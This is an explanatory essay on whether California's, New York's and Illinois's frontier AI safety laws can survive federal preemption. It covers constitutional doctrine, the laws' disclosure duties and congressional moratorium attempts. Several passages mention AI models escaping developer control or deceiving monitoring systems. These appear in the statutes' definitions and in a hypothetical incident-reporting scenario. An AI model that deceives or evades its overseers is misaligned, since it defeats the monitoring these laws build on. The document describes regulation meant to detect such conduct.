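# Can state AI safety laws survive federal preemption or federal inaction?

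## When federal law overrides state law, and when it cannot

California, New York and Illinois have passed AI safety laws that impose duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. These laws apply to frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and among other things they require developers to report certain serious incidents to the state. Congress has passed no equivalent, and federal politicians have tried more than once to override the state laws. Whether those laws last depends first on constitutional law, and also on politics and state budgets. Judges worked out most of the relevant constitutional law in disputes over trucks, telephones, pork and sports betting.

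### The Supremacy Clause and the kinds of preemption

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", which prevails over state constitutions and statutes. A valid federal law can therefore preempt, or displace, a state law on the same matter, leaving the state law without force. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, distinguishes cases where Congress wrote the override into a statute from cases where courts infer it.

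Express preemption is an override written into the text of a federal statute. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) includes examples in its survey of how Congress dealt with earlier technologies. In 1978 Congress pared back federal regulation of airlines and barred the states from making rules about airline "rates, routes, or services". Congress can also act quickly. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a statute that barred state labeling rules of this kind and replaced them with a far weaker federal standard.

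Field preemption does not require an explicit statement from Congress. Courts infer it when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room. The usual example is the registration of foreign nationals. Arizona made it a state crime to break the federal duty to carry registration papers, and in *Arizona v. United States* (2012) the Supreme Court struck the provision down even though it only copied the federal duty. Stricter state rules in such a field are preempted too. Federal law also occupies the field of nuclear safety, but the Congressional Research Service explains that a state law touching a nuclear plant falls inside that field only if it is motivated by safety concerns and implicates a core federal power, or if it directly and substantially affects the plant's safety decisions. If Congress built a similar licensing system for AI models, a state AI safety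 law would be at the center of the occupied field.

Conflict preemption takes two forms. The first applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* (2013), federal law barred a generic drug maker from changing the label approved by the Food and Drug Administration, while state tort law in effect required a stronger warning. Federal law prevailed, even though the manufacturer could have complied with both laws by withdrawing the drug. The second form, obstacle preemption, applies when a company could obey both laws but the state law interferes with what Congress wanted to achieve. It is the loosest of the preemption tests because a court must first decide what Congress wanted. Justice Clarence Thomas rejected it as unconstitutional in 2009, arguing that judges were using it to strike down state laws based on purposes found nowhere in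 a statute's text.

Congress can protect some state laws with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force, but this protection is limited. The federal vehicle safety statute has a savings clause that preserves liability under state common law. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Supreme Court relied on that clause to read the statute's express preemption provision narrowly, but still held that federal law impliedly preempted the injured driver's lawsuit.

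Courts also have a presumption against preemption, under which judges should not read a federal law to displace the states' traditional power over health, safety and welfare unless Congress clearly meant it to. The Supreme Court has called this presumption a cornerstone of its approach but has decided many preemption cases without mentioning it. Since a 2016 decision, several federal appeals courts have stopped applying it to express preemption clauses, while one still does so in areas that states have historically regulated. A state defending an AI safety law could probably invoke the presumption against a claim of implied preemption, but would be unwise to count on it against an express preemption clause.

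### Who can preempt

Congress can preempt state law if it acts within one of the powers the Constitution lists. For companies that sell AI services across the country, its power to regulate interstate commerce would almost always be enough.

A federal agency can also override state law, but only with authority that Congress has given it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ruled that states must follow its methods for depreciating telephone equipment (writing off its cost over time), even when they set the price of local calls. Twenty-six telephone companies and the federal government defended the ruling. They told the Court that the companies' books might already carry as much as $26 billion of inadequate depreciation, enough to threaten the industry's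 ability to modernize. The Court declined to weigh these arguments. The Communications Act of 1934 denied the FCC jurisdiction over service within a state, and Justice William Brennan wrote that an agency "may not confer power upon itself." The FCC's belief that national rules would serve federal policy better did not change the result.

The same principle can favor an agency. In *New York v. FERC* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the federal energy regulator because the statute plainly gave it jurisdiction over sending electricity across state lines. So an agency that wants to displace state AI laws needs a statute that covers the subject. An agency that disclaims authority over a subject may also lose the power to preempt state laws on it, as happened to the FCC in *Mozilla v. FCC*, the net neutrality case.

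The president cannot override state law by executive order alone. The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, treaties, and "the Laws of the United States", which the U.S. Supreme Court held in *City of New York v. FCC* (1988) include both federal statutes and the regulations that agencies properly adopt under them. An executive order with no statute behind it is none of these. The closest case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had directed state courts to give effect to an International Court of Justice judgment concerning Mexican nationals on death row, and the Supreme Court held that his memorandum did not bind Texas. Foreign affairs are a partial exception, since some executive agreements with other countries have displaced state law. Otherwise, a president who opposes a state law can direct agencies to use their existing powers, send government lawyers to court,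 or ask Congress for a statute.

### The anti-commandeering rule

Congress may regulate people and companies, but it may not give orders to state governments. The Supreme Court first struck down a law under this anti-commandeering rule in *New York v. United States* (1992). The statute made states choose between taking ownership of low-level radioactive waste and regulating it as Congress instructed. Five years later, in *Printz v. United States*, the Court struck down a requirement that state and local police run background checks on handgun buyers.

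Both of those laws required states to act, whereas the federal statute in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) made it unlawful for a state to "authorize" betting on sports. New Jersey repealed part of its own betting ban in 2014, the sports leagues sued, and the lower courts sided with the leagues because the statute did not require the state to take any action. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, called the distinction "empty" because an order to keep a ban intrudes on a legislature as much as an order to pass one. He also gave practical reasons for the rule. When Congress regulates directly, voters know whom to blame, and Congress has to fund enforcement itself instead of making the states pay for it.

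The leagues had a fallback argument, that the provision was ordinary preemption. In answering it the Court set out what a valid preemption provision needs:

- It must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress. The Supremacy Clause does not supply one, since it only tells judges which law prevails.
- It must be best read as regulating private actors, not states.

The betting provision failed the second requirement because it commanded only state legislatures. It gave nobody a federal right to run a sportsbook and did not forbid any private person to run one.

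A federal provision can validly preempt state law even if it is worded like an order to states. The airline statute of 1978 provided that "no State" shall enforce certain laws. The U.S. Supreme Court treated it in *Murphy* as a proper preemption provision because in substance it gave airlines a federal right to do business subject only to federal constraints.

The reach of that reasoning matters for any federal ban on state AI rules that puts nothing in their place, such as the moratorium Congress debated in 2025. Fu and Phillips-Robins take *Murphy* to mean that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme regulating the private actors in it. That seems to go further than the opinion does. The airline statute deregulated the industry, and the two requirements do not call for demanding federal rules. But airlines in 1978 still answered to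 federal safety regulators, while AI developers freed from state law might face no federal rule on the same subject. A court would more likely than not uphold a ban that Congress drafted as a right of developers, though a careful drafter would add some federal duty, however light. History supports Fu and Phillips-Robins better than the opinion does, because Congress has typically supplied a federal replacement when it preempted state law.

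Congress can also lawfully bring states into a federal program. For surface coal mining, it let each state choose between running the program itself and leaving it to federal officials, and the Court upheld that arrangement in 1981. Congress could use the same arrangement in an AI statute.

The anti-commandeering rule lets a state refuse to help the federal government, but it does not protect the state's own regulation of companies. California may decline to lend its staff to a federal AI program. If Congress validly gives developers a right to operate free of state safety rules, however, California cannot enforce those rules, and it has no defense under *New York*, *Printz* or *Murphy*. The rule has greatly helped states that legalized cannabis because they needed only to stop punishing people. Congress may ban the drug itself (*Gonzales v. Raich*), but it cannot make a state do so. A state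 AI safety law requires the state to act on private companies, so the rule does not protect it from preemption.

### What federal silence does

If Congress says nothing, state law usually stands because there is no federal law to preempt it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Freightliner Corp. v. Myrick* (1995) involved two accidents in Georgia in which tractor-trailers without antilock brakes jackknifed into oncoming traffic, killing one driver and leaving another paralyzed and brain-damaged. The plaintiffs argued that leaving out the brakes was negligent design under state law. The manufacturers argued that a federal braking standard preempted these claims. The standard set stopping distances so short that trucks needed antilock brakes to meet them. But a federal appeals court had suspended it in 1978, finding that the agency responsible for the standard had ignored how often antilock brakes failed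 on the road. The agency kept the suspended text in the rule book but never put it back into force for trucks.

The manufacturers argued that the lack of a federal standard was itself a federal policy. Justice Thomas, writing for the Court, found no basis for preemption. The statute's express preemption clause applied only while a federal standard was "in effect". The companies could obey state law without breaking federal law, since there was no federal standard to break. And a verdict against them would not frustrate any federal objective on antilock brakes, because there wasn't one.

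Their best authority was *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1978), in which the Court had struck down a Washington State rule keeping the largest oil tankers out of Puget Sound. The Court suggested there that when federal officials decline to use their full authority, their restraint can take on "the character of a ruling that no such regulation is appropriate". It confined that suggestion in *Freightliner*, because in *Ray* Congress had meant to give the federal government all authority over the subject. In *Freightliner*, a court had found the agency's evidence for its brake standard too thin, and no official had decided that trucks should be free of every federal and state standard.

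The question is harder when an agency has considered a rule and rejected it, as in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). The Coast Guard decided in 1990 not to require propeller guards on motorboats. After Jeanne Sprietsma died in a boating accident in 1995, her husband sued the maker of the outboard motor. The Illinois courts held that federal law preempted his claim, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It reasoned that a Coast Guard decision not to regulate one aspect of boating safety was fully consistent with an intent to preserve state authority over it. The Coast Guard had concluded that the evidence did not justify a national rule, not that states couldn't have rules of their own.

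Taken with *Ray*, these cases suggest that a federal decision not to regulate displaces state law only when the officials who made it had the authority to bar state regulation and intended to do so. A general preference for free markets is not enough. In a 1988 case, the Court held that Puerto Rico could regulate gasoline prices after federal oil price controls lapsed, because no remaining federal statute forbade it. *Freightliner* and *Sprietsma* were damages suits rather than challenges to state regulations, which is a reason for some caution, but Thomas wrote in *Freightliner* that states remained free to set their own standards where no federal standard was in effect.

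*Geier*, the case on savings clauses, came under the same vehicle safety statute as *Freightliner* but reached the opposite result because a federal rule existed. The Department of Transportation had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraint systems while airbags were phased in, and a state verdict requiring airbags would have taken away that choice. A permissive federal rule can therefore displace more state law than no rule at all. Frontier AI is still closer to *Freightliner*, because Congress has not passed a statute on the safety of these models and so has not given any official the power to make the kind of ruling described in *Ray*.

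### Objections that need no federal statute

Companies can challenge a state law under the dormant Commerce Clause even when the federal government has not acted. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long read that grant as also limiting the states. Courts almost always strike down a state law that discriminates against out-of-state business. They apply a more lenient test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), to a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike, and strike it down only if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

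*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) considerably weakened this kind of challenge. California voters had banned the sale in the state of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very tight confinement. California eats a lot of pork but produces almost none, so farmers elsewhere bore nearly all the cost of compliance. The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate, but argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. No justice accepted that argument. Many state laws have effects beyond the state's borders, and a company that wants to sell in California can expect to meet California's conditions.

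The balancing test narrowly survived, but the producers lost five to four. Three justices thought judges had no way to weigh pig welfare against farmers' costs. Four, including two of those three, thought the producers had not alleged a substantial enough burden. The four dissenters would have let the balancing claim go ahead. The Court also distinguished the law before it from laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. An AI developer that offers its model to Californians will have trouble showing that it has no such connection. Its better argument would be to show a concrete burden, which gets easier if states impose contradictory requirements.

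The other objection comes from the First Amendment, which limits a government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Companies can invoke it too. When a law compels speech with a particular content, courts ordinarily apply strict scrutiny. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set an easier standard for some commercial disclosures. If the required information is "purely factual and uncontroversial", the state need only show that the requirement reasonably relates to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and does not unduly burden the speaker.

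Most of the argument is about which standard of review applies. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to apply the more lenient standard to a California law that required pregnancy clinics opposed to abortion to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion, but said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court applied strict scrutiny to a California law requiring social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and extremism, and held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. A duty to report that a specific incident happened on a specific date looks much more likely to survive a challenge than a duty to publish a judgment about contested risks. AI safety laws may contain both duties, so a court could strike down one and keep the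 rest of the law.

Congress can authorize state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid, but it cannot authorize state laws that violate the First Amendment.

### Override, inaction and unenforced rules

The conflicts in the following sections fall into three groups, and different rules matter in each. In the first, the federal government tries to override state law, and the dispute is over whether Congress has acted, whether it gave an agency the power the agency claims, and how much state law the override reaches. This group includes the federal efforts against state AI laws and the fights over net neutrality and vehicle emissions.

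If the federal government does nothing, preemption is mostly not an obstacle to state laws. Companies can still challenge a state law under the Commerce Clause and the First Amendment, but one that survives those challenges can stand for decades, as many privacy laws have. The pressing issue is then whether the state has the staff, money, expertise, access to information and legal powers to enforce it.

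In the remaining situation, the federal government has rules it cannot enforce. Cannabis is the main example. The federal ban is valid, but there are too few federal officers to enforce it, and Congress cannot require state officers to enforce it for them. This has helped states that want less regulation than the federal government does. A state that wants more could be worse off with an unenforced federal rule than with none, because a valid federal ceiling, a standard that forbids states to be stricter, binds states even if it is not enforced.

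## The frontier AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois

If Congress overrode these three laws, the public would mainly lose a set of disclosure duties and the fines that enforce them. A company that builds the most capable AI models must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, describe each new model at release, and report serious incidents to the state. No state official approves or rejects a model. California's law is already in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027.

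### The bill that California's governor vetoed

The California law, which the other two largely copy, grew out of a failed bill, SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, much of the industry fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, shows that SB 1047 went much further than the final law. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down completely, and companies that supply computing power would have had to vet their customers. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

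In his veto message, Newsom warned that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. Its near-term priorities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that advice, and legislators narrowed it further to answer its opponents. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation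 which developers the law covers. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025. It too covers only the largest models, though legislators conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that they might then need to legislate again.

### What SB 53 requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained or started to train a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That count includes later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), so a developer can cross the threshold by improving an older model. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

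Nearly every duty depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

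- giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- escaping the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from lawful federal activity and from information that people can already find in similar form elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Most harms people now complain of in AI products, such as a chatbot's effect on one child, are far below the threshold.

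A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, reduces the risk, handles risks from models it uses internally, and protects against theft of model weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's output). The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

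SB 53 sets no limit on how much risk a company may take, so a company could satisfy the law by writing and following a weak framework. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before the law passed, but a company that quietly drops or ignores its framework now risks a penalty.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report needs little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It can include all of this in the system card, a technical document that companies often publish with a model.

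A model can pose risks before release, while only the developer's own staff use it. California therefore requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential.

All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days of discovering them. The term covers theft of model weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, if the result is death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. Even if nobody is hurt, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or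 serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Employees can sue if they are punished. Once they show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them even without the disclosure.

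Only the attorney general can go to court to enforce SB 53's other provisions. The law sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only for large developers, for missing documents, unreported incidents, materially false statements about catastrophic risk and breaches of a company's own framework. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million, for example, must report incidents but faces no civil penalty under the law if it fails to.

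### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. An amendment that Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 replaced that text with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. Illinois's SB 315, which became law on July 6, 2026, is also modeled on SB 53.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
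|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Responsible office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
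| Registration and fees | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Duties that equivalent federal rules can satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | The whole Act, if the federal rules also require audits |

The definitions and thresholds in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. They are very nearly so, but New York requires the framework to explain the company's methods "in detail".

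*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls some of the remaining provisions "a marked departure." The most important difference is probably the regulator. New York is creating a dedicated office, funded by the large developers, that can write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such general power. New York also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has filed a statement naming its owners and contacts and paid its share of the office's costs. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

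Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, combines New York's registration and deadlines with California's whistleblower protections. (CSIS gives the Illinois deadline for incident reports as 15 days, but the enacted text sets it at 72 hours.) SB 315 and California's SB 53 both require, in almost the same words, an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this requirement as going beyond California's law.

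Illinois's main addition is an annual audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor examines whether the developer complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements and how good its internal controls are, but does not have to decide whether the model is safe. Even so, this would be the only regular outside check on whether a developer follows its own framework. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that no infrastructure exists anywhere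 for credible audits of this kind. Illinois has left about a year and a half between the law's signing and the first audits, which may or may not be enough time for that infrastructure to develop.

### Features that affect whether the laws survive

Lawyers at Akerman compare the Illinois law to federal securities regulation, which makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge it. They contrast it with Colorado's AI Act, which in their view tried to tell developers what their models should say or do. A disclosure law costs less to comply with than a licensing system, so it is harder to attack as an undue burden on interstate commerce. It is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, probably most of all where it requires public summaries of catastrophic risk assessments. The other duties seem less vulnerable, because incident reports go to a state office in confidence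 and the duty to comply with the framework regulates conduct. All three laws have severability clauses, so the rest of each law could survive if a court struck down the summary requirement.

Registration in New York and Illinois is closer to licensing, because a large developer can't legally operate there without filing a statement. But the statement only has to identify the company, its owners and a contact, and neither statute lists grounds for refusing it.

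The thresholds limit opposition by exempting almost every business. In May 2026 CSIS counted just three models above 10^26 operations, from two companies, xAI and OpenAI. It relied on public estimates, and newer models have certainly made the count too low, but the companies involved are still few and rich. Because the thresholds are fixed, if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the laws without any repeal or preemption. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues for a definition that changes with the technology, and warns that one drawn too broadly would burden fairly harmless models. In all three states only the legislature can change the threshold, though officials will recommend changes. California's Department of Technology must do so every year, starting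 by January 1, 2027, and should align its recommendations with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. New York's and Illinois's offices will make theirs in annual reports starting in 2028 and 2029, respectively.

All three laws also allow for federal rules that do not yet exist. California and New York let state offices designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Developers may then choose to follow the federal requirements instead. In Illinois, federal requirements can satisfy more of the law than incident reporting, but they must also cover risk mitigation and independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

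These clauses accept guidance documents, so a federal standard can qualify even if it isn't binding. Once a company has chosen to follow a designated document, any failure to meet it violates state law. A state could therefore enforce a standard that the federal government had left voluntary.

SB 53 also states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. This clause changes little, because the Supremacy Clause would have the same effect without it, as it does for the New York and Illinois laws, which omit it. Another clause limits SB 53 more, by making it inapplicable where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A federal agency could therefore set aside a particular California duty without an act of Congress, by signing a contract that no developer could perform while obeying that duty. The New York and Illinois laws have no such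 contract clause.

### One model released in three states

Suppose a large developer releases a new model in all three states in early 2028, when every duty applies, and that no state has designated an equivalent federal rule. The company can do much of the work once:

- One safety framework will do, if it has the detail New York asks for. The company can review it once a year and publish changes once.
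- It can publish a single transparency report or system card, with the risk summaries in the machine-readable format that Illinois requires.
- One audit is enough, because only Illinois requires one.
- It can run the same anonymous reporting channel for staff in California and Illinois, and may as well open it to staff in New York.

Other duties it must meet state by state:

- It sends its summaries of risk from internal use to three offices. California lets the company choose a different reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois must agree to one.
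- It files separate registration statements in New York and Illinois, renews them at different intervals and pays a share of each office's costs.
- It sends the redacted audit report to the Illinois agency and attorney general.
- It gives employees in California and Illinois notice of their rights under each state's law.
- It reports each critical safety incident to all three states, and in Illinois to both the agency and the attorney general.

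Suppose that on March 1 the company learns enough to believe that the model has been deceiving its monitoring systems in the way the laws describe. It must report this to New York and Illinois by March 4 and to California by March 16. The sensible course is to write one report by March 4 and send it to all three states. If the company tells no one, each state's attorney general can sue separately, and the combined penalties can reach $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one. That $7 million is about 1.4 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to these penalties and a trivial sum for the largest.

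### A national standard or a patchwork

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the three laws as the basis of a de facto national standard and called the process "reverse federalism". The GW Regulatory Studies Center finds that the laws form a coherent compliance regime that pulls American regulation toward the European Union's AI Act. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also treats them as a group, built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

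CSIS attributes the convergence, in Europe as well as the United States, to the small number of people and companies involved. The same developers lobbied every government, many of the same experts advised those governments, and state legislators coordinated their bills. Modest proposals close to existing industry practice passed where stricter ones failed. The approach also has bipartisan support. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously (Fortune, 2026), and similar bills are before legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts.

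Critics see the same spread of laws as a growing burden. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants a federal statute that preempts state law. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* warns that states are copying one another's frontier mandates and combining them with child safety rules. It adds that the country already has several distinct patchworks, on subjects such as algorithmic pricing. In reply, the Institute for Family Studies examined 276 AI-related state laws enacted between 2023 and 2025 and found an emerging consensus among them.

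Much of this disagreement comes from counting different laws. R Street and the Institute for Family Studies are both discussing state AI policy as a whole, which includes pricing, chatbots, deepfakes and state budgets. Their claims about that wider policy, right or wrong, have little bearing on the frontier statutes. The example above suggests that complying with a second or third state's frontier statute mostly adds paperwork. Extra paperwork for companies with more than $500 million in revenue is a poor reason to discard the substance of the laws.

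The critics have a better case about the future. New York's office can add reporting requirements by rule. The Michigan bill would define the models it covers by training cost, which would bring in cheaper ones. Three attorneys general may interpret the same sentence differently. Companies that operate nationally will usually build their procedures around the strictest state's law, so Illinois's audit requirement may in effect govern companies across the country, although only Illinois legislators voted for it.

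The similarity of the three laws helps them against a Commerce Clause challenge, because the states do not currently impose conflicting requirements. It does not protect them from Congress, which could preempt three similar laws as easily as one. It may even make preemption easier, since CSIS suggests that the state laws could serve as a blueprint for a federal statute that preempts them. How much would be lost would depend on whether that statute kept the state laws' requirements.

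## Congress: from a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a federal minimum

Members of Congress have been trying to override state AI laws since May 2025, but Congress has not passed any of their proposals. The first would have barred states for ten years from enforcing nearly any law aimed at AI, without setting a federal rule in its place. Later bills paired a narrower override with federal duties for developers, and the most recent proposals would set a federal minimum that states could exceed. Whether SB 53 and the two similar state laws would survive depends on a few operative words in each proposal.

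### The ten-year moratorium

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium in May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that carried most of President Trump's tax and spending agenda. According to the Center for American Progress, the committee's version barred states from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". Before the full House voted, drafters changed the wording to cover laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", and exempted laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

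The ban still let states enforce laws that made AI easier to deploy. It also exempted "generally applicable" laws, a phrase that also appears in most later bills. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, takes it to mean laws that do not single out AI, and concludes that SB 53 would probably not qualify because its duties fall specifically on AI companies. Other laws, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, are harder to classify. The Act forbids copying a musician's voice with any technology, but legislators passed it because AI had made the copying easy. Bullock found no case law that settles how a court would classify such a statute.

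Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, without the 60 votes that most legislation needs to overcome a filibuster. But Senate rules keep out provisions with no real effect on the budget. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio supported a national rule, telling reporters, "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states". He was unsure, however, that the House ban could get through Senate procedure.

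Under the Senate text of June 5, a state would have to accept the ten-year moratorium to receive funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in poorly served areas. Under both versions states could still pass AI laws, though the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* calls it unlikely that they would pass laws they could not enforce.

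Negotiators then cut the ban from ten years to five, but the compromise collapsed. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill, and the rest of the bill became law three days later. The margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's leading advocate in the Senate, voted with the majority after the deal failed. Cruz has pledged to bring the ban back (Center for American Progress, 2025).

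### Could Congress ban state laws and put nothing in their place?

The moratorium's defeat left open whether Congress had the constitutional power to enact it. Its operative clause was addressed to states, and *Murphy* forbids Congress to order state legislatures either to act or not to act. Epstein Becker Green's *Algorithmic Supremacy* applies that rule to a blanket AI moratorium. Hung (2026) argues that the clause differs in kind from ordinary preemption because it goes beyond displacing conflicting rules and "threatens to erase the space for any local voice". As the first section explained, Fu and Phillips-Robins also read *Murphy* as requiring a federal scheme behind any such ban.

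Jared Riggs disagrees in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Riggs thinks broad preemption with no federal standard would be bad policy, but that "like many other bad ideas, it would be within Congress's power". Riggs thinks Congress also has the power to impose a temporary moratorium.

Riggs has the stronger argument, at least where private companies are concerned. Unlike the betting statute in *Murphy*, the moratorium would have given companies a right not to have state AI laws enforced against them. If California had sued a developer for breaking an AI law, the developer could have used the federal statute as a defense and won, as an airline can when a state tries to set its fares.

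LawAI, a research institute, points out that the airline statute preempted much less state law than a moratorium would. The statute left in place state laws on liability for damage done by aircraft, and a ban on every state law regulating airplanes would have been unthinkable in 1978. This difference is a good reason to vote against a moratorium, but it is a weaker argument in court because neither of *Murphy*'s two requirements limits how broad a preemption clause may be.

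The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 is a closer precedent. It still forbids states to tax internet access, and it does not replace state taxes with a federal one. The Center for American Progress contrasts the act's narrow subject and expiry date with the AI moratorium's broad scope. The expiry date mattered little in the end, because Congress renewed the original three-year ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

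The House text was legally weakest where it covered a state's rules for its own agencies. A law on how a state welfare office uses an algorithm does not regulate a private company, so a federal ban on enforcing it frees only the state's own officials. Such a ban looks much more like the command struck down in *Murphy*. Later proposals exempt the states' own use of AI.

The Senate version raised a different legal question because it attached conditions to broadband grants, which Congress may do if states have a real choice about accepting them. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court found that states had no real choice because those that refused to expand Medicaid could lose existing funds worth more than a tenth of their budgets. The broadband grants were far smaller, so that precedent would probably not have allowed a state to keep both the money and its AI laws.

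### The defense bill and the White House framework

House Republican leaders tried again that autumn. By November 17, 2025, they were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, according to the Center for American Progress. Congress passes that bill every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. Trump declared the same month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing preemption. In December the defense bill went ahead without the preemption provision.

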